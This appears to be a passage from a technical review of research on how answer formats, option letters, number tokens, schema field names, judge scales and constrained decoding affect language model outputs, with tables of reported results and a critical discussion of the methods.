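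The letters stay in their usual places, so the prior combines token bias and position bias. The method assumes that, apart from this prior, the order of the options does not affect the probability the model assigns to each option's text. It also needs token probabilities, which GPT-3.5 did not provide, so the researchers estimated them from 100 sampled answers per question.

### Letters and positions in newer models

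Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test of moving the right answer on eight newer models. The figures below are the gaps, in percentage points, between a model's best and worst position on MMLU in English:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
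| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger model size and reasoning both reduce the bias. The evidence for reasoning is stronger. Asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap in every Qwen3 model and in DeepSeek-V4, and DeepSeek-V3.2 became more even in its separate thinking mode. Size had a less consistent effect, since Qwen3-235B had a wider gap than Qwen3-8B when answering directly. The examples in the prompt can also create a bias, perhaps because certain letters are the right answer more often. Five examples widened the gap for the smallest model from 15.3 to 56.9 points.

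A model with a small gap in English can have a large one in another language. With step-by-step answers, GPT-5.2's gap grew from 3.6 points in English to 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's grew from 2.9 in English to 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed at or below 3.4 points in all five languages. The letters and positions moved together in these tests, so the results don't show which of them affected the models' answers.

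*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which models pick the moral of a fable from five options. The researchers compared how often each option was correct with how often each model chose it. For GPT-4o, the two rates differed by no more than two percentage points. Llama 3.3 chose the second option 25.5% of the time, although that option was correct 21.2% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 chose the last option 14.3% of the time, although that option was correct 20.2% of the time. The researchers call this token bias, but the pattern was the same whether letters or numbers labelled the options, which fits a preference for a position better than a preference for a particular token.

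The problem also appears in working systems. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a program that answers questions about scientific literature. The program chose D for 22 of 50 multiple-choice questions. Its developers now ask each question three times with the answer texts in different positions and take a majority vote. Accuracy on their development set rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, but this came from only two changed answers. Like the correction for the prior, the vote reduces the effect of letters and positions without separating the two.

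Letter labels can even make a model less biased. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) examined how models write quiz questions rather than answer them. Nearly all the models put the right answer at D too rarely. Without the letters, they put the right answer first more often. Letters therefore affect writing questions and answering them differently, and removing the letters is not a general remedy.

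### Digits, words and spaces

Similar choices arise when the answer is a number. A grammar can require 7, "Seven", 0.7 or 70%, with or without a leading space. Hamilton and Mimno, whose word-similarity example showed that a leading space can change an answer, compared such choices in eight open models from four families. They used four benchmarks: two for rating the similarity of word or sentence pairs, one for identifying duplicate questions, and one for identifying toxic text.

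Constrained decoding limited each model to one type of answer. The researchers then compared the answers with human labels by rank correlation, which is 1 if the model and the people put the items in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The averages were:

| Answer type | Four smaller models | Four larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Integer | 0.197 | 0.274 |
| Real number from 0 to 1 | 0.507 | 0.497 |
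| Percentage | 0.296 | 0.306 |
| Yes or no | 0.266 | 0.302 |
| Five-point agreement scale | 0.312 | 0.325 |

Real numbers did best on average and in six of the eight models. The exceptions were the larger Qwen model, which did better with percentages (0.659 against 0.609), and the larger Phi model, which did equally well with real numbers and the agreement scale. The format mattered most for the smaller Llama model, which scored 0.420 with real numbers and −0.160 with integers, meaning that it ranked the items slightly backwards with integers.

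These answer types are not exact synonyms, since a yes-or-no answer cannot record degrees of similarity and so carries less information than a real number. Lost information cannot fully explain the results, though, because percentages offer 101 values and still did much worse than real numbers.

Swapping digits for words is closer to a pure change of tokens. Hamilton and Mimno report how strongly each change was associated with better or worse results, as a coefficient that is positive if the change helped:

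| Change | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number words instead of digits | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.41 |
| Leading space | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Newline before the answer | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.13 | −0.11 |

Number words were worse in every model family. Whitespace helped every family except Phi. With a newline in place, adding a space no longer made a clear difference.

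To explain the effect of whitespace, the researchers compared embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent vocabulary entries inside a model. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In the smaller Llama model, the average similarity between an entry and the same entry with a leading space was 0.369, compared with 0.016 for random pairs. The model therefore represents the two versions as related but far from interchangeable.

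Token frequency in the training text might explain the difference. The researchers didn't have the models' own training data, so they used a 16-gigabyte public sample. With the Llama, Gemma and Qwen vocabularies, the versions with a leading space were 2.5 to 2.7 times as common as those without, but with Phi's they were only 1.66 times as common. If models learn better representations of tokens that appear more often in training, these ratios would explain why a leading space helps and why it helps Phi least.

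The evidence for this account is suggestive at best. It comes from four model families, only one of which differs from the rest, and it covers all the twins in the vocabulary rather than digits in particular. Hamilton and Mimno say they have no conclusive evidence of a causal link. The newline result also points to another explanation, that starting a reply with a bare digit may simply be unusual for the models. A newline does not change the embedding of the digit that follows, yet it helped at least as much as the space did in the three families that responded.

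Whatever the explanation, the researchers recommend using digits rather than words, putting some whitespace before the answer, and testing several answer types on the model in question.

### Field names as instructions

Le tested the wording of field names, which are also tokens, using a record with one field for the reasoning and one for the final answer. Le named the reasoning field either "steps" or "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps".

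Each name appeared in two places: the description of the schema in the prompt and the schema that the decoder enforced. Le varied them separately, which gave four combinations. Two of the seven models had these accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Name in the prompt | Name in the output | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| steps | steps | 81.27% | 60.50% |
| steps | instruction | 89.08% | 48.45% |
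| instruction | steps | 84.15% | 63.46% |
| instruction | instruction | 88.10% | 68.46% |

A parser uses a field name only to find the value. The name can also act as an instruction to the model to work step by step, because the decoder forces it into the output before the model starts on the value.

This explains why the wording can matter, but not why it helped one model and hurt the other. Part of the reason may be that the prompt and the output used different field names. Llama-3.2-3B lost 12 percentage points when the prompt described a field called "steps" but the decoder enforced the long name. The model gained 8 points when both used the long name, so the mismatch may have caused the loss, rather than the instruction itself.

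Most programs use one schema for both purposes, so the top and bottom rows of the table are the most relevant to developers. In that comparison, the instruction helped six of the seven models on GSM8K, while Qwen2.5-3B fell from 75.06% to 73.09%.

The evidence is weaker on Math500, a harder set of 500 problems. When only the enforced name changed, the 95% confidence intervals excluded zero for all seven models on GSM8K, with five gains and two losses. On Math500, the intervals excluded zero for only two models, and both were losses. The larger loss was from 41.8% to 24.0%, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model.

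Decoder settings can also reverse the result. On GSM8K, the same DeepSeek model gained 6.4 points from the enforced instruction under greedy decoding but lost 13.4 at a temperature of 0.8. The effects for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B were stable. Le tested only one instruction and did not compare it with a meaningless name of the same length, so length may account for part of the effect.

### Scores that cluster on certain numbers

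Developers often use one model, called a judge, to grade the output of another. The judge usually returns a number on a fixed scale. If it is biased towards some numbers, as models are when asked for random ones, its scores will cluster around those numbers regardless of the text's quality.

Several studies have found such clusters. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, had five small open models rate the helpfulness of replies from 0 to 4. Human raters gave 4 most often, but four of the five models gave most replies a 3. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a judge that preferred 4. Changing the score labels or the order of the score descriptions shifted the distribution of scores somewhat, most for the small Qwen3-8B, but the distribution mostly kept its overall shape. *Auditing Multimodal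 LLM Raters* (2026), a study of clinical scoring, cites earlier findings that judges avoid the ends of the scale.

A cluster could come from a preference for the digit or from a reluctance to give top marks. Asato and colleagues tested the first possibility by asking the same models for random numbers in the same range. They turned the result into a correction:

corrected score for y = s(y) + λ · [log U − log R(y)]

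Here s(y) is the model's score for the number y before conversion to probabilities, and U is the probability each number would have if all were equally likely. R(y) is the probability of y in the random-number test. The adjustment makes numbers that the model overuses in that test less likely and those it underuses more likely. The researchers chose its strength, λ, using human-rated examples.

The correction failed on helpfulness, where it made 3 even more likely because the models had shown little preference for 3 in the random-number test. A general preference for the digit therefore does not explain the cluster at 3.

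The correction helped on other tasks, especially when the random-number request came after a description of the rating task. For sentence-similarity ratings, the average rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.62 to 0.72. Most of this gain came from one weak judge, Llama-3.1-8B, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47.

Reversing the scale is a more direct test. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave judges the same scoring guide with the numbers reversed, so that 1 rather than 5 meant excellent, then converted each reversed score back by subtracting it from 6. A judge that follows the descriptions gives an excellent text 5 on the normal scale and 1 on the reversed one, which converts back to 5. A judge that writes 4 regardless of the descriptions scores the text 4 on the normal scale but 2 after conversion.

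Judge models sometimes give different scores when the same prompt is run again, so the researchers also ran the normal scale twice. They subtracted the agreement between the normal and reversed runs from the agreement between the two normal runs. On a benchmark of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated 97.7% of its scores exactly across the two normal runs, and GPT-5.4 repeated 86.2%. Agreement between the normal and reversed runs was almost the same for both judges, at 80.8% for Gemma-4-31B and 81.9% for GPT-5.4. The reversal therefore lowered agreement by 16.9 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B but only about 4 for GPT-5.4, a difference that the researchers could not have seen without the repeat run.

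Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversal reduced agreement by more than repetition did in 34 of 35 cases. In 25 of these, the difference was clearly above the researchers' threshold of 2 percentage points. Larger models were not necessarily less affected, as the Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters had larger deficits than the one with 27 billion on four of the five benchmarks.

The numbers on a scale influence judges, but the test does not identify a number that judges favour. A scale on which 1 is best is also unconventional, and a judge may simply confuse which end is best. Kim and colleagues suggest scoring each text in both directions and averaging the results, which takes twice as many scoring runs but avoids relying on one direction.

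### What a token swap can establish about cause

If two requests differ only in their tokens and the answers differ by more than chance, the change in tokens caused the difference. To measure how much answers vary by chance, researchers need to repeat the unchanged request. In the judging study, two identical runs at temperature 0 agreed on as few as 64.3% of scores. Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer without such a baseline, so their figures may include changes that would have happened anyway. Random changes largely cancel out in overall accuracy, so they cannot explain a fall from 68% to 41% over thousands of questions.

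Showing why a token swap matters is harder than showing that it does, because one swap usually changes several properties. Replacing "7" with " 7" changes the token's embedding, its frequency in the training data and how well it fits the preceding text. To separate the effects of letters and positions in multiple-choice questions, an experimenter can put every letter in every position equally often and vary the position of the right answer. The model would then favor a particular letter if it had a pure token bias, or a particular position if it had a pure position bias. But this design requires lists with letters out of order, which a model may treat differently from ordinary ones.

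Researchers could test whether embeddings learned in training explain the whitespace effect by training two copies of a small model on texts that differ only in how often digits follow a space. If the explanation is right, the effect should be smaller in the copy that saw more digits without a space before them.

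## Experiments that request the same answer in different formats

Switching formats changes both the instruction and many output tokens at once, so comparing formats reveals less about causes than swapping single tokens does. However, it matches the choice developers face, such as whether to request JSON or YAML.

Do and colleagues compared 15 formats on eight tasks in a study posted in 2024 and presented in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They tested GPT-3.5 and three small open models (Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). Newer models have replaced all four, so the results are more useful for understanding how format effects arise than for predicting how large those effects are today.

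| Group | Formats | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Option answers | the option's letter; the option's text | exam questions (MMLU); judging whether sentences about sport are plausible |
| Wrappers | answer tags; bold; italics; double square brackets; double parentheses; a placeholder to fill in; triple quotation marks | the same two tasks, school mathematics and two reading tasks |
| Lists | Python list; bullets; items separated by a special marker; one item per line | ranking scientific papers; extracting key phrases |
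| Mappings | JSON; YAML | extracting facts such as tasks and methods from scientific papers |

A wrapper is a pair of marks around the final answer that lets a program find it. The researchers asked every question in two ways, once for an answer without explanation and once for step-by-step reasoning, and averaged the results. They scored the multiple-choice tasks by accuracy and most of the others by F1. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of returned items that are right and recall is the share of right items that the model returned.

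### Estimating accuracy from the compliant replies

Do and colleagues estimate task accuracy by dividing usable accuracy by compliance, which assumes that malformed replies are right as often as compliant ones. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, 100 of its replies follow the format, and 60 of those are right. Usable accuracy is 30% and compliance is 50%, so the estimate is 60%. If 20 of the 100 malformed replies are right, true accuracy is 40%. If 90 are right, perhaps because the model often gave a correct answer but added a word that the format forbids, true accuracy is 75%.

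The researchers call an estimate reliable if its margin of error is at most 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. This requires

compliance ≥ 1 / (1 + n · (ε / (t · s))²)

where n is the number of questions, ε is the margin of 0.05, s is the standard deviation of the compliant scores and t is a statistical constant close to 2. In the example, s is about 0.49 and the required compliance is about 66%, so the estimate of 60% fails the test. The study's overall pass rate of 78.3% conceals a range from 67.19% for lists to 82.5% for wrappers.

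The test treats the compliant replies as a random sample of all the replies. It therefore detects when an estimate rests on too few replies, but not when those replies are unrepresentative. If 70% of replies are compliant and 60% of those are correct, an estimate from 200 questions passes, but the true accuracy could be anywhere from 42% to 72%.

If no reply complies, the score cannot be estimated, so the researchers enter 0. These zeros strongly affect some of the averages and therefore the variances used as bias scores.

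### Large gaps and what lies behind them

Mistral's estimated accuracy was 58.69% when it answered with a letter and 4.22% when it had to write the option's text. The second figure is the average of four conditions (8.37%, 8.52%, 0% and 0%), and at most 2.3% of replies in any of them followed the requested format. In one published example, the prompt asked for the text without its letter, and Mistral replied that the answer was "A. yes". The gap shows that Mistral rarely left out the letter when told to, but it is almost no evidence of whether Mistral could identify the correct answers.

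GPT-3.5 scored 61.07% with letters and 42.04% with text. Here too, one of the four text scores is a zero from a condition with no compliant replies. Leaving out that condition for both formats reduces the gap from 19 points to about 6. Llama's published averages are 5.01% for letters and 48.53% for text, but its detailed scores average 29.5% and 24.0%, which reverses the order.

Triple quotation marks caused the most trouble of any wrapper, with compliance averaging 18.55%, compared with 75.05% for answer tags. On the mathematics and reading tasks, Gemma used triple quotation marks or double parentheses correctly in at most 3.5% of replies, and Llama never used the quotation marks correctly. Models that wrote the marks often enclosed too much, such as "The answer is 3" instead of 3, which lowered F1. Estimated scores averaged 24.58% for quotation marks, 28.57% for parentheses and 37.15% for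 the placeholder.

The compliance check accepts only one pair of marks per reply, so a reply with both a heading and the answer in bold fails. This may be why GPT-3.5's compliance with bold on MMLU fell from 98.80% for direct answers to 64.05% for step-by-step answers.

Lists provide better evidence that a format can affect the answer itself. GPT-3.5 seemed almost indifferent to list formats, with averages between 33.73% and 40.50% and a variance of only 7.08. But the averages conceal large differences within tasks. When it extracted key phrases without explanation, it had these scores:

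| List format | Compliance | Estimated F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Python list | 93.5% | 42.25% |
| One item per line | 100% | 37.16% |
| Special marker | 96.5% | 32.19% |
| Bullets | 100% | 8.87% |

The variance of these four scores is about 163. Bullets did better than Python lists at ranking papers, so the differences largely cancelled out in the average. Nearly all the replies complied, so the result hardly depends on the estimation method. The scoring program could still have caused the low score, for example by leaving the bullet marks attached to the phrases. Do and colleagues give no explanation for it.

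Scores were higher in JSON than in YAML by 16.51 points for Gemma, 16.07 for Mistral, 7.28 for Llama and 4.05 for GPT-3.5. The two largest gaps are the least trustworthy, because Mistral's compliance with YAML averaged 5.13% and the researchers classify all the YAML results for Gemma and Mistral as unreliable. The gap for GPT-3.5 is more reliable. On the hardest extraction task, GPT-3.5 scored 20.25% in JSON and 11.76% in YAML when answering directly, with at least 96% compliance in both formats.

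The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of the formats. Llama had a higher estimated score in JSON, but it followed the YAML instructions more often, and its usable F1 averaged 19.7% in YAML and 15.6% in JSON. A developer who discards unreadable replies would therefore have done better with YAML.

### Demonstrations, repeated instructions and fine-tuning

Do and colleagues tried to even out GPT-3.5's results on MMLU across the seven wrappers. They added one or five worked examples to the prompt, repeated the format instruction three times, or fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. The published scores for each wrapper give these results:

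| Treatment | Mean compliance | Mean estimated accuracy | Variance, usable accuracy | Variance, estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 59.8% | 235.33 | 61 |
| One example | 79.2% | 57.9% | 173 | 44 |
| Five examples | 85.3% | 53.2% | 112 | 33 |
| Instruction three times | 68.5% | 58.3% | 378 | 147 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.6% | 73.8% | 0.71 | 0.93 |

The study's best-known result is that fine-tuning reduced the variance from 235.33 to 0.71, which means the standard deviation fell from about 15.3 points to 0.8. These are variances of usable accuracy, although the researchers define bias by estimated accuracy. By that definition, the standard deviation fell from about 7.8 points to 1.0. This is still a large improvement, but much of the original spread came from differences in how often the model complied with the requested format.

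Repeating the instruction increased the variance on both measures. Do and colleagues still recommend it because they compared the variance of usable accuracy before repetition (235.33) with the variance of estimated accuracy after it (146.79). The increase came from the placeholder format, where compliance fell from 96.44% to 9.40%. The researchers found that the repetition confused the model about which placeholder to fill. Excluding that format, the variance of estimated accuracy fell from about 63 to 19, so repetition may help with some wrappers.

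Worked examples reduced the variance on both measures, partly because the better formats got worse. With five examples, mean estimated accuracy fell by more than 6 points, while usable accuracy rose only from 43.5% to 45.5%. Examples helped more when a model could not use a format at all. After a single example, Gemma 2B, a smaller model, went from 0% compliance to 84% with double brackets and 80% with triple quotation marks.

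The researchers fine-tuned the model on 6,500 examples from MMLU's training questions, with three times as many for the weakest wrappers as for the strongest. They then tested it on MMLU with the same seven wrappers. Mean estimated accuracy rose by 14 points, so the model probably learned something about the exam as well as the formats. They didn't test whether the improvement carried over to a new format or another task.

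*Analysing Lightweight Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) shows that tuning on a mixture of formats does not always help. The researchers tuned small models to find names in a text and label their types, such as a gene or a disease, a task called named entity recognition. They used single formats and mixtures, chosen from twelve formats. Training on many formats did not improve performance, and several formats were consistently associated with better results.

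### Testing the familiarity explanation

Do and colleagues attribute the differences to "format token bias". They suggest that some formats are much more common than others in the training data, so models interpret instructions for those formats more accurately and assign their tokens higher probability. This would explain why JSON beat YAML and why fine-tuning helped. It also fits one of Gemma's mistakes, treating a request for a Python list as a request to write a program.

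The researchers didn't measure token probabilities or how often each format appears in the training data, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Fine-tuning would probably also have helped if the models had misunderstood the instructions or the compliance check. For example, a model that puts quotation marks around a whole sentence can produce the marks but has misunderstood what belongs inside them. GPT-3.5's best list format on average put a special marker between items, although the researchers describe that format as much less common than Python lists.

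A newly invented format is a better test because models can have seen little of it in training. Masciari, Orlando and colleagues (2026, *Are LLMs Ready for TOON?*) tested eight open models on a compact notation called TOON, with its rules in the prompt. On a 0-to-1 scale of structural correctness, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 0.779 in JSON and 0.045 in TOON, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.808 in JSON and 0.819 in TOON. Unfamiliarity thus severely handicapped some models, but Llama could work from the written rules. The TOON prompts were also longer, which may have made the task harder for small models.

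Training can apparently remove a format's disadvantage when the formats differ only in notation. *Doc2Dict* (2021) fine-tuned T5, an early Google model, to extract details from requests about flights. The researchers assigned spare tokens to curly braces, which T5's vocabulary lacked. After training, F1 for the extracted details was between 0.949 and 0.951 in JSON, XML, YAML and Python notation.

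Familiar formats can also change which of several acceptable answers a model gives. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) gave models 31 prompts such as "Name a tree" and requested a one-word answer in plain text or in one of five formats. Parikh scored each answer in bits, with more bits for more unusual answers. An answer that makes up half of the other models' replies scores about 1 bit, and one that makes up a quarter scores about 2.

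| Requested format | Change in unusualness from plain text |
|---|---|
| JSON | −0.22 bits |
| XML | −0.23 bits |
| YAML | −0.09 bits |
| CSV (comma-separated values) | −0.09 bits |
| Square brackets | +0.13 bits |

The changes for YAML and CSV were not statistically significant. Requesting JSON mostly made answers that were already favoured more frequent, and the most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories. Individual models sometimes changed their answers completely. In 20 runs, Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in plain text, but always did in JSON. Enforcing the schema lowered the average by only another 0.03 bits, so the request for JSON caused most of the effect.

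Parikh suggests that models learn to answer in JSON and XML when developers train them to use tools, whereas they mostly only read YAML and CSV. The pattern in the table fits this account, but Parikh inferred the training from the results and used only one wording for each format. The account also can't easily explain why YAML had as strong an effect as JSON when the models were asked to "pick a word". They chose "serendipity" in 41% of plain replies, 64% of JSON replies and 65% of YAML replies.

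### Formats that change the task

Two formats can hold the same information but require different work. Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Lost in Formatting*, fine-tuned eight open models separately on six formats for each of six extraction benchmarks. Three of the formats would represent the sentence "Maria left Oslo." roughly like this:

```text
JSON:
[{"type": "person", "text": "Maria"},
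 {"type": "place", "text": "Oslo"}]

XML tags in the text:
<person>Maria</person> left <place>Oslo</place>.

One word per line:
Maria B-person
left O
Oslo B-place
. O
```

In the last format, B marks the first word of a name and O marks a word outside any name. This word-by-word format requires the model to copy the text and label each word, whereas JSON requires it to pick out only the names.

The difference mattered most on BC5CDR, a set of biomedical abstracts. Its texts average 188 words with 19 names each, while the average text in the other benchmarks has at most 35 words. The F1 scores for five of the models were:

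| Model | JSON | Tuples | XML tags | One word per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61.18 | 67.39 | 85.16 | 86.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.28 | 67.36 | 89.78 | 90.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.96 | 45.00 | 88.17 | 88.95 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.64 | 80.46 | 87.94 | 88.61 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 69.90 | 64.77 | 89.44 | 88.99 |

Tuples are bracketed pairs of a name and its type. With JSON and tuples, the models often missed names, and the smaller ones sometimes repeated the same name until they reached the length limit. Copying the text prevented this by keeping the model's output aligned with its input. The study also included a free-text format, but for all eight models its BC5CDR score equals the average of the JSON and tuple scores, to within rounding, so it was probably not measured separately.

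The ranking of the formats reversed on PHEE, a set of short texts about drug side effects with about one item to find in each. Qwen2.5 14B scored 69.73 in JSON and 62.43 with one word per line. The Qwen models tended to mark a word too early in the sentence when labeling the words in order.

Unfamiliarity probably does not explain these gaps, because each model had been trained on the format it used. A better explanation is that the formats differ in how much work they require and in what order. In the MMLU experiment, the wrappers surrounded the same short answer and left the task unchanged, which may be why fine-tuning nearly eliminated the differences.

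Ravikumar and colleagues conclude that closely related formats perform almost identically, because JSON and tuples differed by only 2.29 points on average. The difference was much larger in some cases, such as 21 points for Llama on BC5CDR. Larger models were generally less sensitive to the format, although Mistral 7B was unusually stable for its size.

### Rankings of JSON, XML and YAML

A ranking depends on what the researchers count as success. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *StructEval*, tested whether models could produce or convert 18 formats, from JSON to diagrams and web pages. For formats that need no visual display, the score is

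score = 0.2 × (1 if the output parses, otherwise 0) + 0.8 × share of required elements present

A record that parses but has only three of its five required fields scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. The score measures structure and the presence of specified content, not the ability to solve a problem.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a now-obsolete model that the researchers counted among the state of the art at the time, averaged 75.58 out of 100. Scores varied widely by task, with every model scoring above 95 when writing Markdown or HTML from a description and below 50 when writing Mermaid, a notation for diagrams.

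Masciari and colleagues used the same scoring rule, with 50 tasks for each notation:

| Model | JSON | YAML | XML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.529 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.579 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.848 | 0.903 | 0.513 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.875 | 0.906 | 0.580 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.862 | 0.893 | 0.609 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.871 | 0.868 | 0.488 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.808 | 0.828 | 0.596 |
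| GPT-oss 120B | 0.910 | 0.907 | 0.608 |

YAML scored highest for six models and JSON for the other two, each time by 0.003. XML scored lowest for all eight, although 98.5% of the XML outputs parsed. They lost points because they included only 45.7% of the required elements on average, compared with 80.2% for JSON. The XML questions were probably harder or scored more strictly, which may explain part of the gap. When the models answered each format's questions in TOON instead, they averaged 0.389 on the XML set and just over 0.50 on the JSON and YAML sets.

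Two other studies also found that models did better with JSON than with XML, but a third did not. In *Structure-BiEval* (2026), 14 of 15 models did better with JSON, and the penalty for XML reached 21.7% for MiniMax-M1-80k. The researchers attribute the difference to the large amount of code in training data, but they infer this explanation from the scores. In *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*, Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago found that small models' outputs from clinical notes parsed more reliably in JSON than in YAML or XML. On hard mathematics, *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports almost no difference between JSON and XML for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, while Claude Haiku did about 6 points worse in JSON.

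For entity recognition, whether models score higher with JSON or with marks in the text varies between studies. *LLMs are Better Than You Think* (2025) reports F1 scores for GPT-4o-mini of 77.6 with JSON and 71.3 with marks in the text. The gap was smaller for the stronger GPT-4o, at 82.7 and 80.1. In a small trial for *OpenNER 1.0* (2024), the open model Aya-Expanse 32B did better with marks in the text, scoring 67.42 against 61.46 with JSON. The two studies used different models, datasets and prompts, so it is unclear which of these caused the reversal.

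The format matters less for some newer commercial models. *LitXBench* (2026) tests how well models extract experiments from scientific papers, either as JSON or as program code. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.72 in both formats, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.76 in JSON and 0.77 in code, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.69 in JSON and 0.73 in code. JSON took more attempts, averaging 2.0 to 3.6 across the six models tested, compared with 1.5 to 2.6 for code, so running costs can differ even when final scores are similar. Lee and colleagues likewise found that most recent closed models lost little or no accuracy when they had to use a format.

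No format performs best across all models and tasks. JSON is a reasonable first choice when a program needs a short record, since it usually ranks at or near the top. It is riskier for extracting many names from a long text, especially with a small model.

### Choosing a format from a small sample

*Format Matters* (Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues, 2026) compared JSON, XML and inline key-value pairs on 13 open instruction-tuned models. It used three benchmarks for entity recognition and four for understanding spoken requests, such as extracting the city and date from a request for a flight. The format changed F1 by 2 to 46 points, depending on the model and the dataset. The researchers therefore propose choosing a format for each combination of model and dataset by testing all three on a small development sample.

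A small sample can reveal a 46-point difference between formats but not a 2-point one. If two formats are each right about 70% of the time on separate sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 6.5 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 4,200 questions per format. Testing both formats on the same questions usually reduces the number needed, because some questions are hard in any format. The top format's score also tends to be too high, because it ranks first partly by luck. Developers therefore need new questions to estimate how well that format will work in use.

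## What probability theory says about forcing valid output

Constrained decoding can enforce whichever format a developer chooses by blocking invalid tokens at each step, but this differs from choosing among the valid outputs according to the model's probabilities. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a small example adapted from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

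Suppose a model writes five binary digits and gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step, so each of the 32 strings has probability 1/32. The required format allows 17 of these strings, 00000 and the 16 that start with 1.

One way to get a valid string is to let the model write freely and try again whenever the result is invalid. Since the 17 valid strings are equally likely, this method returns each with probability 1/17. These probabilities form the grammar-conditioned distribution, which is the model's own distribution over whole outputs, restricted to valid outputs and rescaled to sum to one.

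Masking gives a different result. Both digits are valid at the first step, so the decoder writes 0 half the time. After a 0, the mask blocks 1 at all four remaining steps, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2. The 16 strings that start with 1 each have a probability of 1/32.

| String | One free draw | Masking | Redrawing until valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| 10110 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
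| 01011 (invalid) | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

### The chance of finishing validly

The mask checks whether the output can still become valid, but not how likely the model is to make it so. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, write this missing quantity as Φ(v). It is the probability that the output ends up valid if the decoder picks token v and the model then continues without a mask. The grammar-conditioned probability of v is

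q*(v) = p(v) · Φ(v) / Σ p(u) · Φ(u)

where p is the model's own probability and the sum runs over all allowed tokens u.

In the binary example, a free continuation after 0 is valid only if the next four digits are all 0, so Φ(0) = 1/16. Any continuation after 1 is valid, so Φ(1) = 1. The correct probability of starting with 0 is therefore (1/2 × 1/16) / (1/2 × 1/16 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/17.

Ordinary masking treats Φ as 1 for every allowed token. Nie and colleagues prove that a masked step is exact only if Φ is the same for all allowed tokens. They also prove that an efficient method of calculating Φ exactly for every context-free grammar would solve a counting problem that computer scientists believe is intractable, so such a method is unlikely to exist.

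*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that had to complete a call to the function that computes a matrix's rank in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model gave the highest probability, 57.44%, to `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has. It gave 19.21% to the replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which does something else.

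The mask could not block the token `matrix`, because `matrix_power` also starts with it. The model assigned `matrix` a probability of 60.46%, then assigned 99.59% to `rank`, which the mask blocked. The decoder had to finish the name differently, so `matrix_power` ended up with 57.70%. Redrawing would have kept the original odds of about 96 to 1 in favour of `linalg.matrix_rank` over `matrix_power`.

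### Why masking does no harm against a single draw

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, October 2026) seems to contradict this. It proves that masking never lowers the probability of the correct valid answer, as long as the prompt, the reasoning before the answer and the expected format are the same with and without the mask.

Call the correct answer Y* and suppose it has T tokens. At each step t, let Z_t be the share of probability that the model gives to allowed tokens after the preceding tokens of Y*. The mask divides the probability of every allowed token by Z_t. Multiplying over all the steps gives

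P_masked(Y*) = P(Y*) / Z* ≥ P(Y*), where Z* = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T

The inequality holds because each Z_t is at most 1, so their product is too. The proof assumes that the constraint allows Y* and that some allowed token has a nonzero probability at every step. Masking makes the inequality strict if it removes a token with nonzero probability at any step in generating Y*.

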